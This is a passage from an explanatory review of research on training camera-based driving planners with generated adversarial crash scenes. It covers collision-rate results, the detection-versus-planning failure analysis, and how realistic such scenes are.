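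Training on scenes made for the specific planner mattered much more for DiffusionDrive than for SparseDrive. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with scenes made for it, 12.3 with scenes made for DiffusionDrive, and 10.1 with scripted cars alone. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points with scenes made for it and 6.7 with scenes made for SparseDrive. With two planners and three training runs per result, it's too early to say which pattern is typical.

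When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes but replaced the original training paths with their solved escapes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate also fell, from 34.3 to 30.8 per cent. The rest of the drop, to 19.2 per cent, comes from the choice of attacks.

The stand-in did not have to be very accurate. On ordinary recordings, it predicted just over half of the real planners' collisions, and between 60 and 67 per cent of the collisions it predicted were real. When Seyam and colleagues showed the rendered attacks to the unmodified planners, SparseDrive collided in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The scenes without collisions still gave the planner a wider escape route to copy.

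### What happened to normal driving

On ordinary nuScenes recordings, the collision rate fell only slightly after this training, from 0.094 to 0.088 per cent for SparseDrive and from 0.079 to 0.071 per cent for DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.61 to 0.67 metres, while DiffusionDrive's stayed at about 0.58 metres.

Seyam and colleagues reasonably describe this as largely preserving normal driving, but the test is open-loop. UniAD had also done well on the open-loop nuScenes benchmark before it crashed in two-thirds of the NeuroNCAP runs. An open-loop test would also be a poor way to find out whether a planner trained against attacking cars now brakes for harmless ones, because the planner never has to continue from its own mistakes. Counting needless stops over hours of ordinary closed-loop traffic would answer that question.

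An earlier experiment gives some reason for concern. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, the program that later supplied dangerous paths for the Wisconsin experiments. The researchers used STRIVE's scenes to choose the settings of a rule-based planner. The collision rate fell from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent in the generated scenes but rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent in regular scenes. They then gave the planner a second group of settings, which a learned classifier switches on when the last two seconds of traffic look dangerous. With this change, the collision rate was 4.6 per cent in regular scenes and 54.3 per cent in the generated ones.

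### Detected and hit anyway

Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning head because they found that the planner had usually detected the other car before a crash. In NeuroNCAP runs of the unmodified DiffusionDrive, the planner's own detections included the other car before 95.9 per cent of collisions. The figure for SparseDrive was 95.8 per cent. This diagnosis conflicts with much of the evidence on latent states. If it is right, the bottleneck is the planner's decisions rather than its representation of the scene, and a better encoder would prevent very few of these crashes.

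The percentage is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because DiffusionDrive detected the other car in 93 per cent of all runs, so most crashes would fall into the "detected" group whatever caused them. But in the same table, DiffusionDrive failed to detect the car in only about 7 per cent of runs and crashed in 29 per cent, so misses could explain at most a quarter of the collisions even if every miss had led to a crash. It crashed without having detected the car in only 1.2 per cent of runs.

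The definition of "detected" is also lenient, since the planner has to find a car only half of the time while it is between 5 and 35 metres away. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent lowers the share of DiffusionDrive's collisions that count as planning failures to 89.3 per cent, so the conclusion still holds.

A more serious gap is that the analysis by Seyam and colleagues rules out the sensor and most of the encoder as the cause of failures, but doesn't separate wrong forecasts from wrong decisions. A planner can detect a car correctly and still misjudge where it will be in three seconds. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured both abilities in the older planners. When the crossing car was 15 to 25 metres away, UniAD located it correctly 96 per cent of the time, but its forecast for three seconds ahead was right only 63 per cent of the time. Seyam and colleagues would count a crash caused by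 a wrong forecast as a planning failure, although in a world model it would be a fault of the latent dynamics.

How the system was retrained is more informative than the size of the improvement. The collision rate fell by about half while the perception part stayed frozen, so its features must already have contained enough information to avoid those collisions. This agrees with the pedestrian-dummy trials, in which a video model learned to predict the conflict using a frozen encoder.

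It does not carry over to the maze, where the encoder dropped the block. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive learned to detect labelled vehicles, so training rewarded their perception for keeping every car, much as safety labels made the separate encoder keep the block. NeuroNCAP also tests planners only against ordinary vehicles in scenes without rain, because its renderer cannot yet handle pedestrians or bad weather. These tests therefore cannot show whether a planner that reliably detects cars might miss a child or a dog. Weak representation could still plausibly limit how systems handle unlabelled or unusual hazards, but for cars that a detector has learned to find, the evidence suggests that the problem lies in how the system responds after detecting them.

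### Paths without images, images without paths

Training a camera-based planner requires images, a path for the car, and a judgement of whether that path is safe. Earlier generators each supplied only some of these.

STRIVE generates vehicle paths that lead to collisions. It starts from a real scene, represents the movements of all vehicles as vectors in a learned model of traffic, and adjusts the vectors until some vehicle hits the car the planner is driving. It then searches for a path that would have avoided the collision and discards scenes that have none. In one experiment, a rule-based planner crashed in 27.4 per cent of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent of the originals, and 86.8 per cent of the crashes were avoidable. The output consists of positions, headings and speeds seen from above, so it can train a planner that receives such data but cannot teach a video world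 model what a crash looks like.

*Ctrl-Crash* (2025) generates a crash video from a single image, with boxes that mark where the road users should be in later frames. *AVD2* (2025) generates accident videos to help a model describe accidents and explain how drivers could have avoided them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* argues that such generators cannot show the consequences of a candidate action because they do not take the path of the filming car as an input. If a box grows in the picture, the other car may be approaching or the filming car may be failing to brake. A planner comparing braking with driving on must be able to distinguish the two.

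*Ctrl-Crash* also reports that spinning cars look unrealistic, because 2D bounding boxes don't capture rotation well, and that the model struggles when the requested type of crash doesn't fit the starting image.

The newer methods compute the paths first and then render images to match, but the rendered motion doesn't always match the paths. When the Wisconsin team gave its model paths from STRIVE, generated vehicles moved sideways by about 96 per cent of the prescribed distance, but pedestrians by only 84 per cent. If a pedestrian is stepping out in front of a car, that shortfall can turn a collision into a near miss.

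### Who vouches for an invented crash?

A generator learns what is plausible from its training data. If the data contain few crashes, it learns little about which crashes can happen or how they unfold. A driving system trained on its output may then learn to handle the generator's mistakes rather than real dangers. This circularity objection applies whenever a model is used to make up for a shortage in its own training data.

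STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues, penalises movements that are unlikely under its traffic model. The model's training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made it difficult to get any vehicle to hit the planner. The researchers therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for the vehicle closest to colliding. As a result, the check on realism is weakest for the vehicle whose behaviour most needs checking. They also report that STRIVE's attackers behave more realistically than those of a simpler method, but one of their measures is likelihood under the same traffic model, which STRIVE is designed to keep high.

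One reply is that a physical model can keep motion realistic where the data can't. STRIVE and the method of Seyam and colleagues pass their vehicles' paths through the bicycle model, which computes how a car moves from its steering and acceleration. The car turns at a rate of v × tan(δ) / L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. This rules out cars that slide sideways or turn on the spot, without needing crash data.

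The bicycle model ignores friction. At 10 metres per second, with a steering angle of 20 degrees and 2.8 metres between the axles, it allows a sideways acceleration of 13 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply even on a dry road. Seyam and colleagues set extra limits partly for this reason. Physical limits also don't show whether a driver would make a given manoeuvre. That matters less for training than for estimating risk, because practice on an unlikely cut-in can still teach a planner to brake, provided that its normal driving doesn't get worse.

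Another response is to start from real logs, as World Engine does. The street, the traffic and the initial positions then come from a recording, and the generator invents only the last few seconds. By contrast, when engineers use a text prompt to ask the Waymo World Model for a tornado, there is no recording of that scene to check the output against.

World Engine acknowledges that its method cannot discover a type of danger that no car has recorded, and that its images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. An emergency swerve would move the car off that path. On unaltered scenes, UniAD's detection score was nearly the same on NeuroNCAP's rendered images (0.489) as on real ones (0.490). But the renderer produced visible errors when another vehicle was very close, as it is in a collision.

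The remaining reply is to compare the results with real accidents. Of the systems described here, the Wisconsin world model comes closest, since it was trained on real accident videos and tested on recorded crashes. Doing the same for a planner is harder because SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive need images from six cameras, and dashcam collections usually show one view. Seyam and colleagues offer a partial substitute by using different renderers for their training scenes and their test, but both renderers depend on nuScenes recordings.

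Researchers could more easily compare only the paths, checking whether the speeds and angles of generated attackers match those in accident records. The mix of crash types would probably differ, because the search is designed to find a planner's weaknesses rather than common accidents. Head-on crashes were the most common type in STRIVE, probably in part because the rule-based planner could not change lanes.

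The objection is weaker than it seems for training a planner. Seyam and colleagues render each scene with the car taking its escape, so the video generator never has to draw a collision. World Engine only has to determine whether two vehicles would overlap, which is a geometric calculation. The objection still applies to a world model, which must predict what happens when the car does not escape. The 50 rendered scenes all end safely, so a world model trained only on them would learn from a record distorted in the same way as the logs of careful drivers.
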